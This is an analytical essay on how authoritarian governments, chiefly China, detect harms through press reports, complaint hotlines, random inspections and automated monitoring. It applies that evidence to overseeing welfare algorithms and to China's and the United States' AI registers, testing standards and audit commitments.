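Some authoritarian governments know that repression deprives them of useful complaints, and they deliberately leave ways for people to make them. *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship* (Lorentzen, 2009) describes this practice in China. Freedom House ranked the country 181st of 195 for press freedom in 2007, and from 1999 to 2007 China held more journalists in prison than any other state. During the same years, Chinese newspapers and television exposed corrupt local officials, and usually only the local governments concerned objected. If a government like this hears about some harms and corrects them, the claim that complaint-based oversight fails in closed countries is at least too broad.

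### What a ruler gains from bad news

A ruler cannot see for himself whether a county official sells permits or neglects the schools. In a democracy, elections and independent courts help expose such conduct. A ruler without them needs another way to find out, and *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2007) compares two, a secret service and free media.

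The trouble with a secret service is that it can collude with the officials it watches. An official who is caught can offer the investigator a share of the proceeds, and the ruler must then spend money to prevent such deals, for instance by paying agents more than officials could offer. Free media are harder to buy because they consist of many people who do not answer to one another. Suppose that anyone who discovers a bribe will keep quiet for money eight times in ten. A single secret agent then leaves the ruler ignorant 80 per cent of the time, but ten independent reporters would all keep quiet only about 11 per cent of the time. (The numbers are invented.)

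Free media are also dangerous to the ruler, because citizens who read about their neighbours' grievances may act together. Lorentzen notes that in Peru, a single television broadcast showing President Fujimori's security chief paying a bribe quickly led to the government's fall.

Egorov, Guriev and Sonin argue that oil changes this balance. A ruler who depends on taxes from a working economy loses money when officials are corrupt or lazy. One who depends on oil revenue loses much less and so has less reason to accept the risk of a free press. *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009) compares each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of fixed features such as culture or colonial history. It reports that media were less free when countries were richer in oil, and that the difference was larger in non-democracies.

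The test supports the prediction better than the motive attributed to rulers. Oil money also pays for censors and police, and it lets a ruler buy off people who might otherwise demand a free press. Either would produce the same pattern even if no ruler saw journalists as a check on officials.

### A ceiling on bad news

Egorov, Guriev and Sonin treat media freedom as an all-or-nothing choice, while in Lorentzen's model the government chooses how much bad news to allow.

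The model has a central government and a very large number of districts, each with one official. Some officials get an opportunity for corruption, which would bring them a gain *g*. Residents of each district then do well or badly, depending partly on their official and partly on national conditions, such as economic growth. The variable *s* measures how bad those conditions are, from 0 to 1. The chance of a bad outcome is *s* under a corrupt official and (1 − η)*s* under an honest one, where η is the share of bad outcomes that honesty prevents.

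Journalists report on struggling districts until they reach a limit on reports that the government set in advance. The government punishes every official whose district appears in a report. It cannot tell corrupt officials from unlucky ones, so it punishes some honest officials too.

People in the struggling districts read the same reports and decide whether to revolt. A revolt is more likely to succeed if more districts join. While the number of reports stays below the ceiling, readers can work out exactly how many districts are discontented. Once it reaches the ceiling, they know only that the number of discontented districts is at least that high. Fairly bad times and terrible times then look the same in the newspapers, and people in a discontented district cannot be confident that enough others would join.

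This works only if the ceiling is below the level of discontent at which people would revolt if they knew exactly how widespread discontent was. Lorentzen shows that a government that wants to use the press against corruption will choose either the highest ceiling that still prevents a revolt or no ceiling at all. Any higher ceiling would fail to prevent a revolt and would still hide some corrupt officials. Governments with more to lose from being overthrown lean towards a ceiling. Governments whose other ways of supervising officials are weak, or whose economies suffer badly from corruption, gain more from allowing reports.

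### What the ceiling costs

An official deciding whether to take a bribe compares the gain with the added risk of punishment. Let φ be the chance that journalists report on a corrupt official's district, assuming that other officials are honest. An honest official's district does badly only (1 − η) times as often, so its chance of appearing in a report is (1 − η)φ. Corruption therefore adds ηφ to the chance of punishment. If the punishment is *p*, the expected cost of corruption is *p*ηφ, and it deters the official when it is at least as large as *g*. The smallest sufficient punishment is:

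p = g / (ηφ)

The ceiling enters through φ. Let *t* be the value of *s* at which reports reach the ceiling. In better times than that, journalists report every bad outcome, and a corrupt official's chance of exposure is simply *s*. In worse times they can report only a fraction *t*/*s* of bad outcomes, so the chance is *s* × *t*/*s*, or *t*. If every value of *s* is equally likely, averaging over good and bad times gives:

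φ = t²/2 + t(1 − t) = t − t²/2

Suppose that a bribe is worth 100,000 yuan and that honesty prevents half of bad outcomes, so η is 0.5.

| Most districts that journalists may report on | t | φ | Punishment needed (yuan) | Honest officials punished, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no effective ceiling) | 1 | 0.5 | 400,000 | 25% |
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.32 | 625,000 | 16% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.095 | 2.1 million | 5% |

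With the lowest ceiling, the government has to threaten a punishment 21 times the size of the bribe. In all three cases, an honest official expects to lose 100,000 yuan to unjust punishment, which the government has to make up in wages. But Lorentzen assumes that the cost of imposing a punishment rises faster than the punishment itself, so a few severe penalties cost more than many mild ones. If that cost rises with the square of the punishment, deterring corruption costs about five times as much under the 5 per cent ceiling as under a free press.

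The government also limits its own knowledge, because it learns about the districts from the same reports as everyone else, and it knows least when conditions are worst. Under the 20 per cent ceiling, when *s* is 0.4 and officials are honest, 20 per cent of districts do badly and journalists report on all of them. When *s* is 0.8, 40 per cent do badly and half of these never appear in a report.

Software would change two of the model's terms, *g* and η. Suppose a county buys a program to assess welfare claims, and *g* is the trouble an official saves by not checking it. If the supplier keeps the program's workings secret, even a careful official may prevent only a tenth of its errors (η = 0.1). With φ at 0.32, the punishment then has to be about 31 times *g*, compared with about 6 times when η is 0.5. Blaming local officials is therefore a poor way to correct faults they cannot control.

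AI can also change what a report reveals. The government in Lorentzen's model can tolerate reports because each concerns one district, and it forbids journalists to assess the country as a whole. If all counties use the same program from a national ministry, people in every other county can learn something about the ministry from a report about one county's wrongful refusals. A central government would have more reason to censor such a report than one about a county clerk who takes bribes.

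### How well the model fits China

Lorentzen gives several examples of reporting that the Chinese authorities allowed. In 1994 the state broadcaster began *Focus*, a prime-time programme that investigated official corruption. In 2000 the newspaper *Southern Weekend* revealed that unsafe blood collection had infected whole villages in Henan with HIV, often with the collusion of local officials. In 2007 a television journalist discovered that brick kilns in Shanxi held up to a thousand people, some of them children, in conditions close to slavery. After the Sichuan earthquake of 2008, magazines asked why so many schools had collapsed.

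In the earthquake and brick-kiln cases, among others, the Communist Party's propaganda department let journalists investigate for a time and then told them to stop. One editor told Lorentzen that the longer reporting on an incident continues, the more it moves from facts to underlying causes. One investigative programme reportedly had a limit on its percentage of negative stories. Journalists described the general rule as "swat flies but don't beat tigers", meaning they could go after minor officials but not powerful ones.

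A movable ceiling would produce this pattern, but so would slow censors who sometimes missed a story for a week. Lorentzen argues that the steady flow of directives shows a deliberate policy, but the evidence is examples and interviews, with no statistical test of whether censorship tightens when discontent rises. Investigative journalism in China has also shrunk a great deal since 2009, so the examples above are a poor guide to what a Chinese reporter could publish about a faulty algorithm today. The decline is consistent with the model, since a government that finds other ways to supervise its officials needs journalists less.

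Distelhorst (2013), in *Publicity-Driven Accountability in China*, compares publicity to McCubbins and Schwartz's fire alarms, since through it an official's superiors learn of misconduct they may not have known about. Distelhorst adds that publicity also makes the failure common knowledge. Once everybody knows that the superiors know, doing nothing makes them look incompetent or unjust, so they blame their subordinates and make a show of responding. Officials who expect this may give in to a citizen who merely seems able to attract publicity.

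One of Distelhorst's cases concerns Xu Dajiang, who had filed hundreds of complaints against businesses in southern China for breaking consumer protection rules. In 2009 Xu asked the local agency which companies it had punished. The agency refused, calling the information private. Xu sued and lost, then lost the appeal. Influential local newspapers covered the dispute. Soon after winning in court, the agency began using its website to publish details of companies that had broken the rules, though it faced no mass protest or court order. The case shows that publicity can work without legal rights, but Xu had picked an easy subject, since few people in government would openly defend secrecy about dishonest businesses.

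### An experiment with pollution complaints

*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger test of how complaints affect Chinese officials. It covered 24,620 industrial plants that produce more than three quarters of China's industrial emissions. Automatic monitors measure what these plants release, and the authorities publish the hourly readings online. In 2019 more than a third of the plants violated a pollution standard.

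Buntaine and colleagues randomly assigned about one seventh of the plants to a control group, five sevenths to private complaints and one seventh to public ones. The experiment ran from 6 May to 31 December 2020. Every day an algorithm searched the readings for violations, and 12 environmental science students checked the results by hand, since readings can be misleadingly high when a plant has stopped production. They confirmed 5,366 of the 12,596 apparent violations.

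When a plant in one of the complaint groups had broken a standard, a volunteer recruited through one of three environmental organisations complained. Volunteers complained privately either to the local environment bureau, by direct message or through the environment ministry's website or 12369 hotline, or to the company by telephone. To complain publicly, they posted on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform similar to Twitter, and tagged the bureau's official account. The wording was almost the same in all cases. The volunteers filed 2,941 complaints and received 1,161 formal replies, according to Buntaine and colleagues' 2022 working paper on the experiment.

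The table gives the results. The violation figures for the two complaint groups apply the estimated effects to the control group's average.

| | Control group | Private complaints | Public complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a violation on a given day | 0.94% | 0.71% | 0.36% |
| Days in violation per plant over the 240 days | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Sulphur dioxide concentration | – | Little change | 12.2% lower |
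| Organic water pollution (chemical oxygen demand) | – | Little change | 3.7% lower |

Public complaints cut violations by about 62 per cent and private ones by about 24 per cent. Both effects grew during the first months and then levelled off above those averages. The improvement came from plants that had broken the rules in the weeks before the experiment. The volunteers' choice of private channel made no detectable difference, nor did telling both the company and the bureau.

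To find out why publicity mattered, the researchers hired a marketing company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the public posts, which otherwise received fewer than one on average. Bureaus were about 40 per cent more likely to reply to the promoted posts and over 60 per cent more likely to document an inspection of the plant. Their replies were also twice as long. Ten likes are very few on a platform the size of Weibo, so officials were presumably reacting to the possibility that the post would attract much wider attention.

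Before the experiment, officials had told the researchers that preventing unrest over pollution was a main objective of their work. They knew that several bureau directors had lost their jobs over such unrest, but also that the local economy had to grow. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public complaints seem to shift regulators' attention from growth towards avoiding unrest. Bureau chiefs in the last three years of their five-year terms, when promotion is closer, tolerated more violations before the experiment and responded more strongly to public complaints during it. This comparison is suggestive, because the researchers could not assign chiefs to terms at random.

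The researchers also ruled out some other explanations. Public posts did not prompt other citizens to complain, and plants did not produce more missing or suspiciously low readings, which might have indicated tampering with the monitors. Officials did not simply move inspectors from one plant to another either. The researchers had subjected 95 per cent of plants to complaints in some cities and 70 per cent in others. Control plants did no worse in the cities with more complaints, and sulphur dioxide levels in the air there were about 3.5 per cent lower, although that difference is only weakly significant.

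The Unjournal, which publishes its reviews of research, released two evaluations of the working paper in 2023, before the article appeared in the American Economic Review. Kubinec and Reinstein wrote one (*Evaluation 1*, 2023), and an anonymous reviewer and Reinstein wrote the other (*Evaluation 2*, 2023).

### Willingness to act is not detection

For AI oversight, the most important feature of the experiment is that the complaints gave the bureau no new information. The monitors had already recorded each violation, and the bureau could see it before the volunteer complained. Buntaine and colleagues designed the study this way to separate the effect of public pressure from the effect of new information. Their results therefore show how willing Chinese officials are to act on a harm they already know about, but not how likely a harm is to come to light.

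An overseer corrects a harm only if it learns of the harm and decides to act. To use invented figures, suppose officials know about every violation and act on 20 per cent of them, and publicity raises that to 50 per cent. Thirty more harms in every hundred are then corrected. If officials are just as willing to act but learn of only 5 per cent of a welfare algorithm's errors, the same publicity raises the share corrected from 1 per cent to 2.5 per cent. Public pressure works best where somebody has already measured the harm, and no government publishes hourly figures on its welfare software's errors.

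The repairs were also unusually cheap. When the researchers accompanied inspectors, they saw that nearly all the large plants already owned the equipment they needed and sometimes switched it off to save energy. Officials only had to make the companies switch it back on. By contrast, correcting a fraud-detection model can mean reopening thousands of cases and paying people back. A local government that fears unrest may find it easier to silence the complainants.

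The experiment also involved civil society, since its volunteers came from environmental organisations that the government tolerated. One organisation in Jiangsu province had filed 1,579 public complaints on its own in 2018, using the same published readings. The researchers were in daily contact with their partner organisation and heard of no reprisals. This is evidence that a country in the CIVICUS Monitor's lowest band can contain pockets of fairly free complaint, but it is weak evidence about what happens outside them. No comparable organisations in China are known to audit the algorithms of public agencies.

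In these results, private complaints moved officials much less than public ones, which creates a difficulty for a government that wants information without risk. Judging by Lorentzen's model, a private hotline is the safest channel for the ruler, because the government hears about a bad official and the other districts do not. But it also gave local officials the least reason to act, so a government that wants them to respond to complaints has to accept some publicity.

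### Hotlines and petitions in practice

Chinese people use these channels heavily. The environment ministry's complaint platform received 1,860,149 complaints between 2017 and 2019, a little over half of them by telephone. The people who made them evidently did not think complaining about pollution was too dangerous.

During the eight months of the experiment, people unconnected with it filed 271,859 pollution complaints. Only 5,478 of these, or 2 per cent, were explicitly about violations by the monitored plants, although those plants cause most industrial pollution. The others mostly described a bad smell or dirty water near the complainant's home and did not name a source. These people had detected a harm but could not attribute it. Detection and attribution are also filters that AI incidents pass through.

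Figures on complaints about AI are much harder to find, and any official count would probably be far too low, because a delivery rider complains about a fine and a benefits claimant about a stopped payment, not about the algorithm behind it. A hotline can still be useful in such cases if somebody looks for patterns. Several hundred complaints about stopped payments from one county in one month would point to a common cause.

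Most complaints about local government go to a general hotline, 12345, or to the websites of city and county leaders. Since 2019 Beijing has ranked its districts by how often they contact complainants, solve their problems and leave them satisfied. Such rankings give local officials a reason to act on private complaints, but also to press people to say they are satisfied.

Two experiments have tested how officials respond to requests for help. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) sent online requests to 2,103 Chinese counties, and about a third replied. Counties were considerably more likely to reply if the writer hinted at collective action or at telling higher officials. In the other experiment, on pollution complaints, threatening to go to a higher level of government made no measurable difference. This may be because the ministry could already see complaints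 made through its platform, whereas superiors cannot see requests made through a county's own website in the same way.

In the other experiment, by Distelhorst and Hou (2014), local officials were 33 per cent less likely to help people with Muslim names than people whose names did not suggest an ethnic minority. A channel that works for the majority may therefore be much weaker for the groups most exposed to police surveillance.

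People who get no answer can petition a higher office, if necessary in Beijing, but this is riskier. Local officials have often sent people to intercept petitioners and bring them home, and some have held them in unofficial jails. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how the central government judges local officials partly by how well they prevent petitions, so an official can improve his record by either solving the problem or stopping the person who complains.

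### The delivery riders

The best Chinese example of an alarm about an algorithm is *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System*, a long investigation published by the magazine Renwu in September 2020. It described how the scheduling software of the two main food delivery platforms, Meituan and Ele.me, kept shortening the time allowed for a delivery. Riders lost money when they were late, so they rode against the traffic and jumped red lights. The software then used their faster times to set even shorter limits.

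The report spread widely online, and both companies responded within about a day. Ele.me said it would let customers choose to wait five or ten minutes longer, which many readers saw as shifting the responsibility to customers. Meituan promised riders eight minutes of leeway. In April 2021 a Beijing labour official spent twelve hours delivering food for a television programme and earned 41 yuan, about six dollars. In the terms of oversight theory, an outside report (a "fire alarm") had prompted a small direct inspection by an official (a "police patrol").

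Rules followed in July 2021, when seven government bodies told the platforms not to assess riders by the "strictest algorithm" and to relax delivery times. National rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They cover much more than delivery, but one article requires companies that use algorithms to schedule work to protect workers' rights when setting pay, hours, orders and penalties.

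This case is close to a complete fire alarm. Riders noticed the harm, journalists attributed it to software, and the government acted against powerful companies. Together with the misuse of health codes in Henan, it shows that outsiders in a closed country can prompt some correction of harms from automated systems. It does not show that officials regularly correct such harms. By late 2020 the government had begun a broad campaign against the power of internet companies, and it might have regulated the platforms anyway. The correction was also incomplete, since excessively short delivery times were again among the targets when the internet regulator launched a new campaign on algorithms in November 2024.

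Chen Guojiang, a rider in Beijing, ran chat groups in which thousands of riders shared advice and complained about the platforms. Police detained him in February 2021, five months after the magazine report, and held him until about the end of the year. The government had taken up the riders' complaint, but it detained one of the people best placed to raise further ones. Lorentzen's model suggests a reason. A network of riders can inform the government, as a report about them does, but it also gives the riders the means to act together.

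Researchers could test how far the delivery case generalises by copying the pollution experiment. Anyone with an account can check for some faults in consumer AI products, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice about medicines. Volunteers could report such faults to regulators, privately in some cases and publicly in others, and record which the companies fixed. As with pollution, the test would measure only the response to faults that someone had already found, and the researchers would have to be sure the volunteers were safe.

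### What these channels leave out

Chinese complaint channels seem to work best for harms that have many visible victims, can be blamed on a private company or a minor official, and are cheap to fix. Late or dangerous deliveries meet these conditions, and an investment app that cheats its users would partly meet them.

Complaint channels most clearly miss the harms that the central government causes on purpose. Lorentzen lists the military, ethnic conflict, religion and the inner workings of the party among the subjects closed to independent reporting. Software that helps police track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, involves at least two of these subjects. Nobody can use a hotline to report that such a system flags the wrong people, because the complaint would look like opposition to the policy. The same is true of AI that censors political speech.

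Hotlines only receive complaints about harms people have noticed, so they also miss harms that victims cannot see, whoever causes them, such as an overcharge by a credit model. They therefore do not replace the campaign groups that, in open countries, collect data and look for patterns.

If officials respond to publicity because they fear unrest, they will respond less to harms whose victims are few, scattered or unpopular. Twenty thousand delivery riders fined in one city can block roads, so officials have much more reason to help them than to help forty disabled people in different counties whom a program has wrongly refused an allowance. This is true even if both harms are equally well documented and each of the forty has lost far more than a rider.

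It is harder to say whether complaint channels would catch a ministry's faulty welfare algorithm. If the central government believes that a county misused the program, it may want to hear about it, and a county official will take the blame. If the program itself is at fault, complaints from many counties would show that the ministry was responsible, so the officials who read them first would have a reason to describe them as separate clerical errors. Whether the central government learns the truth depends on how many levels of government a complaint must pass through and whether journalists are allowed to compare the counties.

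### Smaller and oil-rich autocracies

Lorentzen doubts that many other governments could copy the Chinese system. They would need to stop reporting quickly once it reached the permitted limit and prevent any serious criticism of the national government. They would also have to avoid censoring more than they had planned, since officials who expect the press to be silenced have no reason to fear it. This takes a fairly united leadership and a disciplined propaganda department. A similar system is perhaps most likely to work in Vietnam, where a single party also controls the press and the careers of provincial officials.

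The size of the country matters as well. China has roughly 2,800 counties, so a scandal in one of them reveals almost nothing about the others. In a country with ten districts, one scandal concerns a tenth of the country, and the official responsible may be a relative of the president. This makes it hard to separate local failures, which journalists may report, from national ones, which they may not. A ruler of a small country can also supervise officials more directly and needs outsiders less.

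Egorov, Guriev and Sonin's theory predicts less media freedom in oil-rich autocracies, but their argument does not apply as well to hotlines. A private complaint gives the government information without helping citizens coordinate, so even a ruler with little need for good officials might accept it. Bahrain, for example, has a national complaints app called Tawasul. It is less clear whether officials act on the complaints they receive. In the Chinese experiment, private complaints had a modest effect even though the officials who received them worried about unrest and promotion. Both worries should be weaker where oil money lets a ruler calm discontent with subsidies and tolerate idle officials, so a complaint about a faulty algorithm may receive only a polite reply. This remains a prediction, because there seems to be no comparable experiment in an oil-rich autocracy.

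## Inspection, automatic monitoring and compulsory data as substitutes

An overseer that receives few complaints can look for harms itself. Inspections have an advantage in a closed country because they don't depend on a free press or on claimants brave enough to contact it. They can also find harms that victims never notice. But inspectors work from records, most of which come from the companies and officials under inspection.

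### Six kinds of patrol

The table lists six ways to look for AI harms without an outside complainant, and the people best placed to falsify the results.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Each system's name, owner and purpose | A list of systems to inspect | Developer or agency, by leaving a system out or describing it vaguely |
| Tests before release | Test cases and access to the system | Failure rates on those cases | Developer, by tuning the system to the test or submitting a different version |
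| Inspection of logs | Records of inputs, outputs and changes | Unusual patterns, causes of failures | Deployer, by deleting entries or never recording them |
| Random re-examination | A random sample of decisions and the evidence behind them | An estimated error rate | Agency, by altering files; inspector, by overlooking errors |
| Compulsory incident data | Reports from developers and deployers | Numbers and causes of incidents | Company, by staying silent or calling the incident something else |
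| Outside audit | Documents, interviews and access to the system | A judgement against a standard | Company, by choosing a lenient auditor or hiding documents |

The methods are most useful together. Suppose a national audit office wants to check the welfare software that wrongly flags irregular earnings as concealed income. From a register, the office can see that 40 counties have the same program. Without the register, it might inspect one county and never learn about the other 39. Before the counties switch the program on, the office can run invented claims through it and compare the results with the correct answers. Later, the logs might show that refusals doubled after an update in March, and the office could review a random sample of refusals to estimate how many were wrong.

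Tests before release find only the failures that the testers thought of. If all the invented claimants had steady office jobs, for example, the welfare program would pass even if it mishandled claimants with other kinds of work. Sidhu and colleagues point out that systems in everyday use also fail in ways that earlier testers did not anticipate.

Logs can show how a failure happened if they record more than the final decision. Sidhu and colleagues list what investigators may need: how users interacted with the system, what any AI agents did, when the system's task or permissions changed, and who approved design changes. Developers already search their own logs in stages. Fast filters screen inputs and outputs, slower classifiers re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of pooled logs look for problems that the filters missed. The filters can raise so many alerts that staff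 struggle to check them all. They also catch only what they were designed to catch, so a filter for weapons instructions will not flag a polite letter that wrongly refuses a disabled man his allowance.

Compulsory reports depend on companies' willingness to make them. An overseer can check for missing reports using records that companies do not control, such as insurance claims or hospital admissions.

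### How many decisions an inspector must check

Random re-examination is probably the best substitute for complaints in detecting a faulty welfare algorithm, because nobody has to suspect a fault beforehand. The inspector picks decisions at random, obtains the original evidence, such as payslips, and decides each case again without looking at the software's answer.

If a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen decisions are all correct is (1 − p)^n. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error, the inspector therefore needs:

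1 − (1 − p)^n ≥ 0.95, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Suppose the ministry makes a million decisions a year and wrongly refuses 20,000 households, an error rate of 2 per cent. The formula gives 148.3, so the inspector must check 149 decisions.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Decisions to check |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

When the error rate is low, the number of files needed is about three divided by that rate. The size of the country hardly matters, and 149 files would be enough even for a ministry that made ten million decisions.

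A single error proves little, since every agency makes some. To estimate an error rate of about 2 per cent to within one percentage point, the inspector would need to check roughly 750 decisions, which is still a small job for a national audit office.

How many decisions an inspector must check depends heavily on where the inspector looks. If 100,000 of the million decisions were refusals, then one refusal in five was wrong, and checking 14 refusals would give a 95 per cent chance of finding an error. A narrower fault is harder to find. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 1,000 of the country's 5,000 seasonal workers and nobody else. For the same chance of finding an error, an inspector who samples from all decisions must check 2,995, while one who samples only seasonal workers must check 14. But the second inspector has to know that seasonal workers are worth checking, which a complaint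 from one of them would have revealed.

The calculation also assumes that nobody tampers with the files. If the ministry learns of the inspection and quietly corrects nine tenths of the wrongful refusals in the archive, the error rate falls to about 0.2 per cent, and a sample of 149 has only a 26 per cent chance of including an error. The audit office could prevent this by copying each decision on the day the software makes it. It could also send in invented claimants, whom local officials cannot tell from real ones.

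States have long checked the American food stamp programme by reviewing a random sample of cases, some of which federal reviewers recheck. For years the federal government rewarded states with low error rates and penalised those with high ones. The method is statistically sound, but the states were producing the figures by which they were judged. In 2017 Virginia and Wisconsin each paid about $7 million to settle Justice Department allegations that they had biased their reviews to make their error rates look lower.

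### What happened when China automated its air monitors

China's central government judged city officials partly by air pollution readings that the officials themselves supplied, and it suspected tampering. From about 2013 it introduced monitors that sent their readings automatically. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the change to estimate how much pollution the cities had been hiding.

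They used news reports to find the day on which each of 123 cities automated its monitoring, then used a regression discontinuity design to compare readings from 654 stations just before and just after that day. Pollution rises and falls with the weather, traffic and factory output, but there is no reason for any of these to jump on the day that officials change how they report it. A sudden jump in the readings therefore suggests that the earlier ones were false. Cities made the change on different days, so a single national event is unlikely to explain the results.

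Reported concentrations of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose by 35 per cent as soon as monitoring was automated, and they stayed higher. The average increase was 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022). That increase alone is nearly twice the World Health Organization's recommended limit for annual average PM10. If false reporting explains the whole increase, the cities had been hiding at least a quarter of their PM10 pollution.

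The estimates were positive in more than 70 per cent of the 123 cities, and the increase was statistically significant in 33. Chance alone would have produced about three significant increases. Manipulation was evidently common, although the data are not enough to identify which of the other cities took part.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in an earlier version of the paper, found more underreporting in poorer cities. If the new equipment simply gave higher readings than the old, there would be no obvious reason for the difference to be larger in those cities. Satellite measurements offer another check because city officials cannot interfere with them. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, repeated the analysis and found no jump in satellite measurements across the full sample. With different weather data, they found a jump in part of the sample, but it was too small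 to matter. They also reproduced the main results, which held up under other ways of accounting for the weather.

After China automated its air pollution monitoring, online searches for face masks rose by 200 per cent and searches for air filters by 28 per cent. Greenstone and colleagues infer that people had been buying too little protection because they did not know how bad the air was. So a patrol that publishes its findings can help victims recognise a harm. It can also help people complain about it, as published readings helped the volunteers in the Chinese pollution experiment.

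The study gives strong reason to distrust error rates that agencies calculate for their own AI systems. Automatic transmission would help, since software that decides welfare claims can send a copy of every decision to an audit office before local staff can alter it. But an air monitor measures the harm itself, while the software's record shows only that it refused a claim, and someone still has to work out whether the refusal was wrong. If the software misreads irregular earnings, its log will contain the same mistake, and the audit office could receive a million authentic records with nothing to identify the 20,000 that are wrong.

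### Targets and false figures

Officials also had the same reasons to want low readings after automation. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, studied what happens when officials report on targets the government has set. In 2004 China began giving each province ceilings for several kinds of accidental death, and officials who exceeded one risked their promotion. Reported deaths then often came in just below the ceiling and much less often just above it. A safety drive in December might explain some of this, but accidents are hard to control so precisely, and it is much easier to change how an office counts deaths.

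Air pollution figures showed the same pattern before automation. Cities reported their own number of "blue sky days", and Ghanem and Zhang found in 2014 that their readings clustered on the good side of the cutoff. If a government told its counties to keep their algorithms' error rates below 2 per cent, it should expect many reports just below that limit. The clustering is useful evidence because an inspector can look for it without access to the files.

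Officials can also corrupt the people who do the measuring. In late 2016 China's central government took about 1,500 air monitoring stations away from local governments and hired six private firms to run them. Yang (2026), in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*, summarises a study of the results by Fisman, Wang and Ye. Local governments began to favour the firm that ran their city's monitors when they awarded other contracts. After a city signed such a contract, pollution readings from its monitors fell while satellite measurements stayed the same. The effect came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. By a rough calculation, collusion cancelled between 65 and 130 per cent of the reform's improvements in the cities concerned.

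Some tampering was crude. In a 2018 case in the city of Linfen, people blocked the monitors' air inlets, sprayed water on the sensors and pointed electric fans at them, which lowered readings by 30 to 50 per cent. The authorities detained 16 people, including environmental officials and staff of the monitoring firm, and a court sentenced the former head of the environment bureau to two years in prison.

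Yang doubts that the contracts show collusion on the scale that Fisman, Wang and Ye suggest. A city might hire the firm that already runs its monitors simply for convenience. The satellite data cover squares 10 kilometres across, so they could miss a real fall in pollution next to a station, for example if officials had moved the dirtiest businesses a few kilometres away. Yang adds that the reform was still worthwhile if it made cheating more expensive, since a local government that used to alter readings for nothing now had to award a contract. This seems right, and AI inspectors may likewise be worth having even if some agencies manage to win them over.

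### China's registers

China already monitors AI on a large scale. Under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which also cover delivery scheduling, companies must file details of certain algorithms with the authorities and carry out a security assessment. 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview of Chinese AI regulation for the law firm Han Kun, explain that the duty applies to algorithms with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". The rules also forbid companies to charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits, and require them to offer a way to switch off personalised recommendations.

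Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) confirms that chatbots and other generative AI services have a separate register with the same trigger. A service with its own model must file with the national regulator, while an application that only uses a filed model registers with a local office. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), a notice of 20 November, gives the latest totals. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025.

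| | End of 2025 | 31 October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services filed with the national regulator | 748 | 1,245 | 66% |
| Applications registered locally | 435 | 955 | 120% |

In September and October 2026, the regulator accepted 133 new services, or about two a day. Three of them run on mobile phones and one imitates a human companion. Applications must also display the name of the model they use and its filing number. This information could help a victim more than the security assessment does, because someone who gets dangerous advice from a shopping app can see which company's model produced it.

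Since November 2025 the assessments have followed a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It grew out of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), by TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards. The 2024 document names more than 30 risks, according to *Translation Snapshot*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Some, such as algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, would also appear on a Western list. A related draft standard on training data, which CSET translated, groups the main risks under four headings: content that violates "socialist core values", discriminatory content, commercial violations, and violations of other people's rights.

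A company first checks its training data. According to a commercial guide by Tech Jack Solutions, the data fail if more than 5 per cent break the content rules. The company then tests the model's answers, either itself or through a contractor. Under the 2024 document, testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions from a prepared bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. They also check that the model refuses nearly all forbidden questions without refusing too many permitted ones.

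By the sampling formula, 1,000 random questions have a 95 per cent chance of exposing any fault that affects at least 0.3 per cent of the question bank. The test is quite good at finding problems that the bank covers, but it cannot find any others. The company also writes its own question bank, so it can leave out questions its model answers badly.

The registers' checks cover harm to citizens as well as to the government, but the government's interests determine which systems are checked. A biased chatbot must be assessed because it communicates with the public and could influence opinion, while a biased benefits model can stay off the generative AI register even though it may do far more damage to the people it assesses. Companies also have a stronger reason to prevent forbidden political answers than insulting ones about disabled people, because they could lose their licence to operate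 over the former but would more likely just have to apologise for the latter.

### Auditors and secret tests in the United States

The American government has mostly asked companies to monitor themselves. On 29 September 2026, after a series of safety failures, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

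The accord contained no deadlines, but in December the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent committee of its board to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

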